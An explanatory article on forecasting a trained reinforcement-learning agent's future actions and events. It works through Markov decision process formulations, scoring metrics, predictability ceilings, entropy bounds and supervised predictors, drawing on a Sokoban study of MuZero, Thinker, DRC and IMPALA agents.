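# Forecasting a trained agent's future actions: supervised prediction, inner states and world-model rollouts

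## What it means to forecast a trained agent's actions

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result, and acts again. Training adjusts the agent to favor actions that lead to higher numerical rewards. Once developers stop adjusting the agent and put it to work, it follows a fixed policy, which is a rule that gives the action it will take in any situation, or the probability of each action it might take.

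People who share a road or a building with a trained agent would like to know what it will do next. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which Chung, Niekum and Krueger believe is the first formal comparison of how predictable different types of these agents are, the example is a self-driving car. Other drivers can plan around a left turn if they know it is coming, and an engineer warned early that the car will run a red light may have time to stop it. Researchers also forecast the actions of agents built on language models. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a model to check a web-browsing agent's proposed action before it is carried out. The model predicts what the agent would go on to do and which pages it would land on, up to the point where the task succeeds or fails.

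Engineers have to forecast a trained agent's actions because they don't know which situations it is about to meet. They can already run a copy of the policy, which is a program, on any situation they choose.

### The missing states

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At time step $t$ the environment is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The agent then receives a reward $R_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ with a probability $P(s,a,s')$ that depends only on the current state and action. Each step is called a transition. The policy $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

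An action forecast covers the next $L$ actions, where $L$ is the horizon. Its target is

$$P(A_{t+1}, \ldots, A_{t+L} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

The current action sits on the right of the bar because it needs no forecasting: anyone with the policy and the current state can work out $A_t$, or at least its odds. For the later actions, write $s_0, a_0$ for the current state and action. Then

$$P(a_1,\ldots,a_L \mid s_0,a_0)=\sum_{s_1,\ldots,s_L}\;\prod_{k=1}^{L} P(s_{k-1},a_{k-1},s_k)\,\pi(s_k,a_k).$$

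This formula sums over all possible paths of future states. For each path, it multiplies the chance that the environment moves to the first state by the chance that the policy then picks $a_1$, and continues in the same way to the end of the path. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, builds the probability of a trajectory from the same alternating factors and notes that the environment's factors are usually unknown. So an observer with a full copy of the policy usually knows only the policy's half of the factors.

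Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a corridor toward a junction, and only at the junction can it see whether a certain door is open. The robot always turns left if the door is open and right if it is closed, and the door is open on 70% of days. An observer who has read all of the robot's code watches it one step before the junction. Summing over the two states of the door gives a left-turn probability of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$. The observer can't be sure which way the robot will turn, even though its policy contains no randomness. The 70% figure isn't in the code, so it has to come from records of earlier days or from a model of the door.

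The door varies from day to day. In other environments nothing varies, and the observer is uncertain only because they don't know the rules. The sum then reduces to a single path with probability 1, which the observer still has to identify.

The agents in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) have memory, so their policy depends on the whole history of observations, and they can act differently in two situations that look identical. The formula still holds if the "state" includes the agent's memory, but a forecaster who sees only $S_t$ and $A_t$ has less information than the policy uses.

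### Events, and why they are not counts

Often nobody cares about the exact moves. The question is whether the car will run a red light in the next minute, by whatever route. Let $g(s,a)$ equal 1 when the event of interest happens and 0 otherwise. An event forecast is an estimate of

$$P\big(g(S_{t+k},A_{t+k})=1 \text{ for at least one } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } L \mid S_t, A_t\big).$$

Reinforcement learning has an older, similar-looking quantity called the generalized value function. It is the expected value of $\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k g(S_{t+k},A_{t+k})$, a count of future occurrences in which a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later ones less weight. If $g$ marks presence in a particular state, this is the successor representation, which belongs to the family that *Predictive representations* (2024) surveys.

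Chung and colleagues point out that a count is not a probability, and it can exceed 1. If an agent sits on a tile forever and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the discounted count for that tile is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$, while the probability that the agent will be there within five steps is 1. The same count can also describe cases that an observer would want to distinguish. Over five steps without discounting, an expected count of 1 could mean one certain visit, or a 20% chance that the agent arrives immediately and stays for all five steps.

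Counts remain popular because they can be defined recursively. The count from now on equals what happens now plus $\gamma$ times the count from the next state on, so a learner can improve its estimate after every transition, a technique known as temporal-difference learning. Chung and colleagues note that this doesn't carry over directly to their targets, which have a limited horizon and do not add up over steps.

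### Neighbouring problems

Imitation learning also starts from recordings of what an agent did, but it uses them to train a new policy that picks an action for a given state, so that another system can act. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) describes the aim as reproducing demonstrated actions. A forecaster with a copy of the agent's policy already has a perfect imitation, but still needs to know which states the agent will encounter. For example, a copy of a robot that turns left at open doors and right at closed ones doesn't show whether tomorrow's door will be open. A forecaster also has to predict the agent's mistakes, whereas an imitator may be better for leaving them out.

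*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) is a borderline case. During training, a language agent is prompted to list its own next $K$ actions, and the target is the $K$ actions that followed in the episode. This matches the target above, except that the list begins with the current action. But the agent is forecasting itself, so training on the forecasts can change how it acts, which can't happen with a fixed policy and a separate predictor.

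In opponent modelling, a player predicts the other players' actions to choose its own moves better. Chung and colleagues distinguish their problem from this because they predict several steps ahead and don't learn a policy for a player. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) is closer to their problem. Its observer network watches agents in past episodes, then predicts an agent's next action in a new episode, the object it will end up consuming, and its discounted state occupancy. That observer has to infer each agent's goals from behaviour, whereas in Chung and colleagues' problem the observer can have the agent's policy and still be unable to predict its future actions.

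Safe reinforcement learning constrains or corrects what the agent does. Forecasting leaves the agent alone, and the forecast event need not be dangerous.

Explaining a past action is easier than forecasting a future one in one respect, because the state that led to it is on record. People often hope that a good explanation will also let them predict the next action. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) instead trains an external model to predict behavior without first explaining it. The external model learns from the long reasoning that some language models write before they answer, and it forecasts, for instance, how likely the language model is to repeat its answer on a rerun. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of a frontier language model that only read the same text. If this holds more widely, being able to explain behavior convincingly does not guarantee being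 able to forecast it.

### Scoring a forecast

Chung and colleagues score action forecasts by exact-sequence accuracy, the share of forecasts in which all $L$ actions are right. They use $L = 5$, so a forecast with four correct actions counts as wrong. With four directions of movement there are 1,024 possible sequences of five moves, so random guesses will rarely be right. But the score can be unreasonably harsh. Moving up and then left usually ends on the same square as moving left and then up, yet a forecast that swaps the two counts as a total failure. The score also doesn't show whether the error came at step one or step five, which matters to anyone who has to keep out of the agent's way.

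Per-step accuracy, the share of individual actions forecast correctly, is more lenient than whole-sequence accuracy and easy to over-interpret. At 90% per-step accuracy over five steps, the share of sequences forecast entirely correctly depends on how the errors are distributed. It is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, if errors are independent, 90% if each sequence is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 50% if every sequence with an error has exactly one.

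The two scores can rank forecasts differently. Suppose an agent will go left twice with probability 0.4, up then left with probability 0.3, and up twice with probability 0.3. Left-left is the best forecast of the whole sequence, since it is right 40% of the time, compared with 30% for up-left. But up-left is better at predicting individual actions, getting 65% of them right on average, compared with 55% for left-left.

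Neither accuracy depends on how confident the forecaster is. Suppose the delivery robot turns left on 70% of days, and one forecaster gives that turn a 70% chance each day while another gives it 99%. Both name "left" as the likely action, so both are right on 70% of days. Log loss distinguishes them. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, averaged over cases, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the first forecaster scores 0.61 and the second 1.39. Chung and colleagues train their predictors to minimise log loss, which is also called cross-entropy. Log loss is hard to interpret alone. A few confident misses can outweigh a thousand decent forecasts, and a loss of 0.61 might mean that the predictor is poor or that the robot's turn depends on a door nobody can see yet. How much of the loss any predictor could remove depends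 on how predictable the policy is in its environment.

Many events are rare, which makes accuracy a poor measure of how well they are forecast. If an agent steps on a certain tile in 5% of cases, a forecaster who always answers "no" is right 95% of the time without ever predicting the event. That forecaster's F1 score is zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" forecasts that come true) and recall (the share of actual events that were forecast), $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a version averaged over classes because an agent never steps on many of the squares of its board.

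F1 has limitations too. It gives no credit for a correct "no", it depends on the probability threshold for answering "yes", and it counts a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad, which is an odd weighting for forecasts about red lights. It also changes with the base rate, so an F1 score means very little unless the base rate is reported with it. A forecaster who always answers "yes" gets an F1 of about 0.10 when the event happens 5% of the time and 0.67 when it happens half the time.

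### World models, inner states and three kinds of agent

A predictor that receives only $S_t$ and $A_t$ has to learn everything else from recorded behaviour. There are richer inputs to give it.

A world model is a learned approximation of how the environment responds to actions. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state, so it can stand in for the missing factor $P$ in the sum. *World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that such a model is not a perfect simulator. The difference between its predictions and what the environment does is called model error. In a rollout, the policy chooses an action for the current state, the world model predicts the next state, and the process repeats from the predicted state for as many steps as one wants. *Ctrl-World* (2025) applies this to robot manipulation. The policy proposes a short run of arm movements, the world model generates the camera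 images that would follow, and the last of those images goes back to the policy.

Records of one agent's behaviour show only what followed the actions it took. If a delivery robot has never turned left at a closed door, its logs do not show what would happen if it did. This gap may not matter much for forecasting the same robot, since its policy will not turn left there either, as long as the simulation stays close to situations the robot usually encounters.

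The inner state is everything the agent computes on the way to its current action. It exists before the next state arrives, so a forecaster with access to the machine may use it. What it contains depends on how the agent decides. Chung and colleagues distinguish explicit planners, which search with a model of the environment; implicit planners, which behave as if they plan although nobody gave them a model or a search procedure; and non-planners, which do neither. They study four agents:

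- MuZero, an explicit planner by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, runs a fresh tree search through hypothetical action sequences before every move.
- Thinker, an explicit planner by Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, learns for itself how to consult a learned model, typically with 19 imagined steps before each real one.
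- DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the implicit planner of Guez and colleagues, is a network with memory that runs several rounds of internal computation per move.
- IMPALA, the non-planner, takes its name from the large-scale training method of *IMPALA* (2018); in the forecasting study it is a convolutional network without memory.

The label "implicit planner" originally described DRC's behaviour. Guez and colleagues found that DRC generalised to new puzzles, learned from fairly little data, and solved more puzzles when they made it idle for a few steps at the start, as if it used the extra steps to plan. Bush and colleagues later found plans inside a DRC agent and could steer it by editing them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that DRC's weights encode part of a transition model, so people who say that DRC has no model mean that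 it has no separate one.

The label "non-planner" is also questionable. Guez and colleagues trained DRC with IMPALA's algorithm, so the two differ more in their networks than in their training. The performance gap also shrinks with more training. After 20 million steps, their DRC solved 80% of the test levels in the puzzle described below and a large feedforward network solved 14%; after a billion steps, the figures were 99% and 96%. Chung and colleagues trained their agents for 25 million transitions, close to the stage at which that gap was widest.

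### Sokoban

The forecasting experiments use Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. In the version that Guez and colleagues released, the grid is 10 by 10 with four boxes. The easiest set has 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing, and the agent gets 120 steps per level. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.01 per step, which encourages it to finish quickly.

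Chung and colleagues had several reasons for the choice. The levels vary a great deal, so they can test a predictor on levels it has never seen. A level usually has more than one solution, so it isn't enough to solve the puzzle and assume that the agent will do the same. And the game rewards foresight, which gives planning agents something to plan. (In general form Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which computer scientists know no efficient method.)

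For action forecasts, the predictor must predict the agent's next five moves. For event forecasts, the researchers paint one random empty square blue, and the predictor must predict whether the agent will stand on it within five steps. The blue square doesn't affect play or reward, so the agent has no reason to register it. This makes it a fair stand-in for events that matter to a bystander but not to the agent.

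Standard Sokoban is also deterministic, with the whole board in view, and Chung and colleagues had their agents always take the most probable action instead of sampling. The board and the agent's memory therefore determine the next five moves, with almost nothing left to chance, and a wrong forecast comes from something the predictor failed to learn or information it did not receive. By contrast, the delivery robot's policy fits in one sentence, but the forecast still fails on three days out of ten because of the door.

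## How predictable the policy itself is

The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor can reach for a given agent, using given information about it. For example, if a delivery robot's turn depends on a door that the predictor cannot see, a bigger network or another year of logs will not improve the forecast of that turn.

### The ceiling

Let $X$ be everything the predictor receives before it makes its forecast, for instance the current state and action, and let $Y=(A_{t+1},\ldots,A_{t+L})$ be the actions that follow. Given $X$, some sequence is the most likely one. The ceiling is the probability of that sequence, averaged over the situations in which the predictor has to make forecasts:

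$$\Pi(X)=\mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\max_{y}P(y\mid X)\Big].$$

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, define the ceiling this way for the next item in a time series, and their proof carries over to whole sequences. Suppose that a predictor, on receiving $x$, names the sequence $y$ with probability $q(y\mid x)$. (If it never randomises, one of these probabilities is 1.) All it knows about the future comes from $x$, so its chance of being right is

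$$\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,P(y\mid x)\;\le\;\max_y P(y\mid x)\,\sum_y q(y\mid x)\;=\;\max_y P(y\mid x).$$

Averaging over $x$ gives $\Pi(X)$. A predictor that always picks the most likely sequence reaches this limit. The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it applies to neural networks, simulations and human experts.

One step before the junction, the highest accuracy a forecaster can expect is 70%, by always predicting that the robot will go left. A forecaster who instead imitates the robot's variety, predicting "left" on a random 70% of days and "right" on the rest, is correct only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time.

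Statisticians have long studied this ceiling on prediction accuracy through the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Equivalence between Time Series Predictability and Bayes Error Rate*, proved that the ceiling is 1 minus this rate if each possible next item counts as a class and the history counts as the features. *BER-PEF* (2026), which applies the idea to human movement, treats the limit as relative to the data, the task and the way the data are represented. An agent's predictability likewise depends on what the forecaster wants to predict and what they can see.

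Estimates of predictability can vary widely depending on what is being predicted. Song and colleagues analysed mobile-phone records and put the limit on predicting a person's next location at 93%. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) gives about 71% and attributes most of the difference to people staying where they are. When the time steps are short, predicting that a person will stay in the same place is nearly always right, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know where the person will go. A robot that spends most of its day waiting at a charging point would look very predictable for the same reason.

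The ceiling also depends on the horizon $L$. For exact sequences, it can only fall or stay level as $L$ grows, because getting six actions right includes getting the first five right. For forecasts of whether an event will happen within $L$ steps, the ceiling can fall and then rise. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of reaching a certain tile at each step. Over one step, a forecast of "no" is right 80% of the time. Over three steps, the agent reaches the tile 49% of the time, so the best forecast is barely better than a coin toss. Over ten steps, it reaches the tile 89% of the time, so a forecast of "yes" is usually right.

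### Entropy and Fano's inequality

Log loss has a limit of its own, the conditional entropy

$$H(Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(Y\mid X)\big],$$

measured in bits. A forecaster who assigns probabilities $q$ has an expected loss equal to this entropy plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q$ matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. For the robot the entropy is $-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3=0.88$ bits, or 0.61 with natural logarithms. That is exactly the loss of the forecaster who gave the left turn a 70% chance every day, so this forecaster has nothing left to improve. The one who gave it 99% could have avoided 0.78 of their loss.

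Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, connects entropy with accuracy. If $M$ sequences are possible and a predictor is wrong with probability $e$, then

$$H(Y\mid X)\;\le\;h(e)+e\log_2(M-1),\qquad h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

To see why, imagine telling someone who has the forecast what the agent did. You first tell them whether the forecast was right, which takes $h(e)$ bits on average. If it was wrong, you tell them which of the other $M-1$ sequences occurred, which takes at most $\log_2(M-1)$ more bits. The full message identifies the agent's sequence, so its average length can't be less than the entropy.

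*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a simpler form of the inequality for outcomes that are equally likely beforehand. The probability of error is at least $1-(I+1)/\log_2 M$, where $M$ is the number of possible outcomes and $I$ is the information, in bits, that the forecast carries about the outcome. There are 1,024 possible sequences of five Sokoban moves, so $\log_2 M = 10$. If an agent were equally likely to take any of them and the predictor's input supplied 5 bits of information about which one, the predictor would be wrong at least 40% of the time.

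It could also be wrong far more often. The missing 5 bits might mean that 32 sequences remain equally likely, in which case the highest possible accuracy is 1 in 32, about 3%, rather than 60%. Fano's inequality is exact only when all the sequences other than the most likely one are equally likely. The robot has only two possible outcomes, so there is only one other, and the inequality gives the correct error of 30%.

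Even with two outcomes, entropy does not determine the ceiling on accuracy when some situations are more predictable than others. Suppose a second robot's observer knows the turn for certain on 12% of days and faces an even chance on the other 88%. The entropy is again 0.88 bits, but the ceiling is $0.12+0.88\times 0.5=56\%$. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) likewise notes that entropy and the best achievable error measure different aspects of predictability for sources whose output is nearly certain most of the time but occasionally close to a coin flip.

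Some researchers estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy from entropy. Song and colleagues got their 93% by estimating entropy from how well each person's record of locations compresses, then solving Fano's inequality for the accuracy. This method can put the ceiling too low or too high. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the compression estimate converges slowly, so it usually overstates the entropy of short records and makes the ceiling too low. In their 2022 paper, Xu and colleagues generated artificial series with known ceilings, including one with three states that repeats its current state with a set probability, and the entropy method put the ceilings well above the true values. Their own estimates, from bounds on the Bayes error rate, were mostly much closer. They also note that well-designed algorithms have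 sometimes beaten a ceiling estimated from entropy, so those estimates must have been too low.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

An agent may be hard to forecast because its policy samples actions instead of always taking the most probable one, because the environment responds at random, or because the observer can't see some fact that is already settled. The ceiling on forecast accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose a robot's action depends on whether a door is open, and an observer without a camera can forecast it with at most 70% accuracy. A camera would remove the uncertainty if the door's position is already settled when the observer makes the forecast, but not if a gust of wind will open or shut the door a moment later.

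Suppose the robot now passes five such junctions, one per step, and each door is open on 70% of days independently of the others. The best forecast is five left turns, which is right $0.7^5=17\%$ of the time. The entropy is five times 0.88, or 4.4 bits. (Fano's inequality gives an upper bound of 28% on accuracy, which is again loose.) If one switch controlled all five doors, the best possible accuracy would be 70% again, so the predictability of single steps doesn't determine the predictability of a sequence.

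If an agent in a fully deterministic environment takes its most likely action 90% of the time at every step, its most likely five-step sequence has probability $0.9^5=59\%$. This agent is more than three times as predictable as the robot, even though its policy is random and the robot's is deterministic. We therefore can't infer much about the ceiling from a policy being deterministic unless we also know what the policy reacts to. In the same building, a robot that drove straight on whatever the doors did would be perfectly predictable.

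Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, offer a way to separate the policy's randomness from the environment's. They measure predictability by the entropy rate, the average entropy per step of the agent's path through its states over an endless run. In each state they compare two quantities. The first is the entropy of the next state when the action is still unknown,

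$$l^\pi(x)=-\sum_y P_\pi(x,y)\log P_\pi(x,y),\qquad P_\pi(x,y)=\sum_u \pi(u\mid x)\,P(x,u,y).$$

The second is the entropy of the next state once the action $u$ is known, averaged over the policy's choices. They prove that the second is never larger than the first, and that the two are equal when the policy is deterministic. Any difference therefore comes from the policy sampling its actions. In a fully deterministic environment the second is zero, so the first comes entirely from sampling.

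Their measure is about how predictable states are, though, which can be quite different from how predictable actions are. An agent that always presses "forward" on a slippery floor has perfectly predictable actions even though its states are unpredictable. The comparison also assumes that the observer sees the full state, so it doesn't account for facts hidden from the observer.

### What more information can add

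Suppose the predictor receives something extra, $Z$, on top of $X$. Its ceiling can't go down, because it could always ignore $Z$. In symbols,

$$\max_y P(y\mid x)=\max_y\sum_z P(z\mid x)P(y\mid x,z)\;\le\;\sum_z P(z\mid x)\max_y P(y\mid x,z).$$

The two sides are equal when the same sequence is a best guess for every value of $z$. Extra information therefore raises the ceiling only if it sometimes changes the best forecast.

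If the observer has a camera that reads the robot's door correctly 90% of the time, whether the door is open or closed, then following the camera is right 90% of the time, and that becomes the new ceiling. But if the camera is right only 60% of the time, the door is still more likely open than closed even when the camera reads "closed". The best forecast remains "left" every day, and the ceiling stays at 70%. The less accurate camera still lowers the entropy from 0.88 to 0.86 bits, which a forecaster who gives probabilities can use, but it doesn't improve exact-sequence accuracy.

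The same reasoning applies to the agent's inner state. If the inner state is a fixed function of the state and action that the predictor already has, then $P(y\mid x,z)=P(y\mid x)$ and the ceiling stays the same. This is true of the memoryless IMPALA agent that Chung and colleagues trained, because its hidden layers can be computed from the current board and the network's weights.

Access to DRC's inner state can raise the ceiling on prediction accuracy, because its memory may hold information that the current board lacks. Similarly, a robot's inner state can contain sensor readings that an outside observer doesn't have. If its laser scanner has already detected the door around the corner, a predictor with access to the robot's inner state could in principle go from 70% to 100% accuracy.

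### Information that is present but hard to extract

In Chung and colleagues' experiment, giving MuZero's plan to the predictor raised its accuracy from 40% to 87%. This seems to contradict the point above. If the agent's search before each move has no random element, the plan is a function of the current state and can't raise the ceiling on accuracy.

The explanation is that a ceiling assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption processing never adds information, a result known as the data processing inequality. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (a different Xu), replace the unlimited predictor with a stated family $\mathcal V$ of allowed models, such as all networks of a certain size. The family's conditional entropy is the lowest expected log loss that its members can reach,

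$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$

where $f[X]$ is the forecast that model $f$ makes from $X$. The usable information in $X$ is the amount by which access to $X$ lowers this loss, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$. If the family contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information.

When predictors must come from a restricted family, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message under RSA encryption with a known public key. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same information about, say, the message's topic. But a language model can easily work out the topic from the plain text and can make almost no use of the encrypted version. MuZero's search does something similar by producing a plan,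 which gives the predictor the search's result. The board already determines the coming moves, but working them out from the board alone means redoing the search, which a small network trained on 50,000 examples evidently can't do well.

A program that samples its actions normally uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long stream of numbers. The seed fully determines the "random" actions, so they are an extreme case of dependence on a hidden fact. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a cryptographically strong generator turns $k$ random bits into $n$, the true entropy is only $k$ bits, but it is close to $n$ for an observer who lacks the seed and whose computing time is limited to a polynomial in $n$. (The theorem applies to generators of this strength, which cryptographers believe exist but have not proved to exist.) For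 practical purposes, then, the 59% figure for the agent that takes its most likely action 90% of the time still holds for a forecaster without the seed.

The size of the training set is a separate limit. A larger family never has a higher $H_{\mathcal V}$, since it contains all the smaller family's models, but this holds for the best model in the family, which training may not find. With few examples a flexible family may fit the noise in them. For a family whose log probabilities stay between $-B$ and $B$, Xu and colleagues show that an estimate of usable information from $N$ examples is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, within

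$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the truth. Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit pure noise. Both terms typically shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 examples, the smallest and largest training sets in the forecasting study, would tighten the guarantee by a factor of about seven. That is probably optimistic, because the theorem assumes independent examples and neighbouring steps of one Sokoban game are anything but independent.

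### What a measured accuracy can show

The accuracy a forecast can reach depends on how predictable the policy is in its environment, given what the observer can see. Low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is erratic, because the predictor may be at fault. In standard Sokoban, for example, the IMPALA agent without memory chooses its next five moves based on the visible board alone. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 100%, and any shortfall is due to the predictor, unless the five moves run past the end of a level into a new one.

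Two of the harder settings that Chung and colleagues built lower the highest accuracy any predictor could reach. In one, the environment replaces the agent's action with a no-operation 25% of the time. After a failed move, a memoryless agent sees the same board and picks the same move again. On a long straight walk this hardly matters, because the next five choices are "up" whether or not a move fails. On a path that turns at every step, the most likely sequence is the one without failures, and it occurs only $0.75^5=24\%$ of the time. In the other setting, the game randomly shows the character up to one step away from its true position, so the agent's choices depend on random draws that no predictor can foresee. Chung and colleagues designed both settings to make the world model inaccurate. But even a perfect model of the dynamics could not restore the accuracy possible in the original game,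 so a drop in these settings may come partly from this lower limit. Their remaining setting, which uses a smaller world model, avoids this problem for IMPALA and DRC, since neither agent uses the world model to act.

Except in cases like Sokoban, where the rules determine the ceiling, people have to infer it from results. An accuracy of 60% shows that the ceiling is at least 60%, give or take sampling error, but not how much higher it could be. A plateau doesn't prove that a predictor has reached the ceiling, even if larger networks and more data have stopped helping. For example, a predictor of encrypted messages would level off near chance even though its ceiling was 100%.

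Log loss also limits the ceiling only from below. A predictor's expected loss is at least the entropy, so it gives an upper limit on the entropy, but Fano's inequality needs a lower limit to rule out a high accuracy. With natural logarithms, the ceiling is at least $e^{-\text{loss}}$. For the robot forecaster's loss of 0.61, this means a ceiling of at least 54%, which is correct but well below 70%.

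An upper limit has to come from knowledge of the process, such as the fact that the door is open on 70% of days and nobody can see it, or from reruns. Suppose an engineer can restart the agent from situations that look the same to the predictor, with everything the predictor can't see drawn afresh. Let $c$ be the share of pairs of runs in which the agent takes the same $L$ actions. For any set of probabilities, the sum of their squares is no larger than the largest one and no smaller than its square, and it follows that

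$$c\;\le\;\Pi(X)\;\le\;\sqrt{c}.$$

Two runs of the delivery robot agree 58% of the time, so the highest accuracy any predictor could reach is between 58% and 76%. Finding this range doesn't require training a predictor. In standard Sokoban, two runs of the IMPALA agent from the same board always agree, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%.

Reruns are easy in a simulator but mostly impossible in a building or on a road, where the same situation seldom occurs twice. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in time-series forecasting, where the true distribution of the future given a detailed history can't be determined from finite data when the underlying process is unknown. For most deployed agents, the best accuracy achieved so far is a lower bound on the highest possible accuracy, and nobody knows how large the gap is.

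## Learning to predict actions from recorded behaviour

The most direct way to forecast the actions of an agent with a fixed policy is to record what the agent does and train a separate network, the predictor, on the recordings. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because an observer can see which five actions follow a given moment by waiting five steps.

### From recordings to training examples

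The observer records the agent's run and pairs each state and action with the next $L$ actions. Suppose $L=2$ and a robot goes forward, forward, left, forward. The target for the first state and action is "forward, left", and the target for the second is "left, forward". The last two steps have fewer than two actions after them, so the observer drops them or fills in the missing actions with an end-of-episode marker. For an event forecast, the target is 1 if the event happened within the next $L$ steps and 0 otherwise.

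Given an input $x$, the predictor assigns each possible continuation $y$ a probability $q_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to lower the log loss, or cross-entropy, over the $N$ examples:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A fair test holds back whole episodes, and in Sokoban it uses new levels, so that the predictor faces situations it has not seen. With $L=5$, neighbouring examples have almost the same board and share four of their five target actions. If the observer held back random individual steps instead, the predictor could score well by remembering the step before.

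Chung and colleagues assume that the log comes from the deployed agent. They suggest that transitions from the agent's training might also work if the training and deployment environments are similar, but they leave this for future work. Earlier versions of the policy produced those transitions, so some would pair a state with an action that the finished agent no longer takes.

### Why the predictor can ignore the states in between

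The predictor learns from recorded continuations without computing the sum over paths of future states. Each continuation is already a random draw from the distribution that the sum describes, because the environment followed one path and the policy responded to it. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore moves the forecast toward the true probabilities, even if the intermediate states were not recorded.

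The delivery robot's turn at the junction depends on a door. After 1,000 days, the log contains about 700 left turns and 300 right turns, all after the same approach to the junction. A predictor trained on this log will forecast a left turn with about 70% probability, without any representation of a door. It would learn the same probability if those turns had depended on a light or a parked trolley instead.

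Skipping the intermediate states avoids one source of error. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) estimates quantities at a future step directly because small inaccuracies in a learned model accumulate over a rollout. However, a direct predictor mixes the policy and the environment together. If the building manager starts propping the door open, someone with a separate model of the door only has to change one number, whereas the direct predictor needs new recordings and keeps forecasting from the old situations until it gets them.

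### Independent, joint and action-by-action outputs

The predictor can output a separate set of probabilities for each future step. With four actions and five steps, the network has 20 outputs. They all depend on the same input, but the forecast for one step does not depend on the agent's actions at the other steps, so the predicted probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its five actions.

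Predicting each step separately can go wrong when the agent has two routes. Suppose it has to reach a square diagonally across from it, and it goes up then right half the time and right then up the other half. If nothing in the predictor's input shows which route the agent will take, the correct forecast at each step is 50% up and 50% right. Multiplying these gives every combination a probability of 25%, so half of the total goes to "up, up" and "right, right", which the agent never does. If the predictor has to output a single sequence, the two moves are tied at both steps. Tiny errors in its estimates break the ties, and if they favour the same move both times, it forecasts one of these impossible sequences.

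If the agent takes "up, right" 60% of the time, the ties disappear and the predicted sequence is a real route. But the probabilities are still far off. "Up, right" gets 36% instead of 60%, and the two impossible sequences get 48% in total.

Choosing the most likely action at each step separately can produce an impossible sequence, even without ties. Suppose the agent has to go two squares up and one to the right, and is equally likely to move right first, second or third. "Up" has a probability of two thirds at every step, so the forecast is "up, up, up". This forecast always gets two of the three actions right, but never the complete sequence. Forecasting any one of the three possible routes would get the complete sequence right a third of the time.

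Machine translation has the same problem. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives the example of "Thank you", which can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank". A model that chooses each word independently can't allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön".

Predicting each future action independently suits per-step accuracy better than exact-sequence accuracy. The same distinction applies in multi-label classification, where a system assigns several labels to one item. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that good probabilities for the individual labels are enough to minimise the share of wrong labels. To have the best chance of getting every label right, the system must predict the most probable combination, and that depends on which labels tend to occur together.

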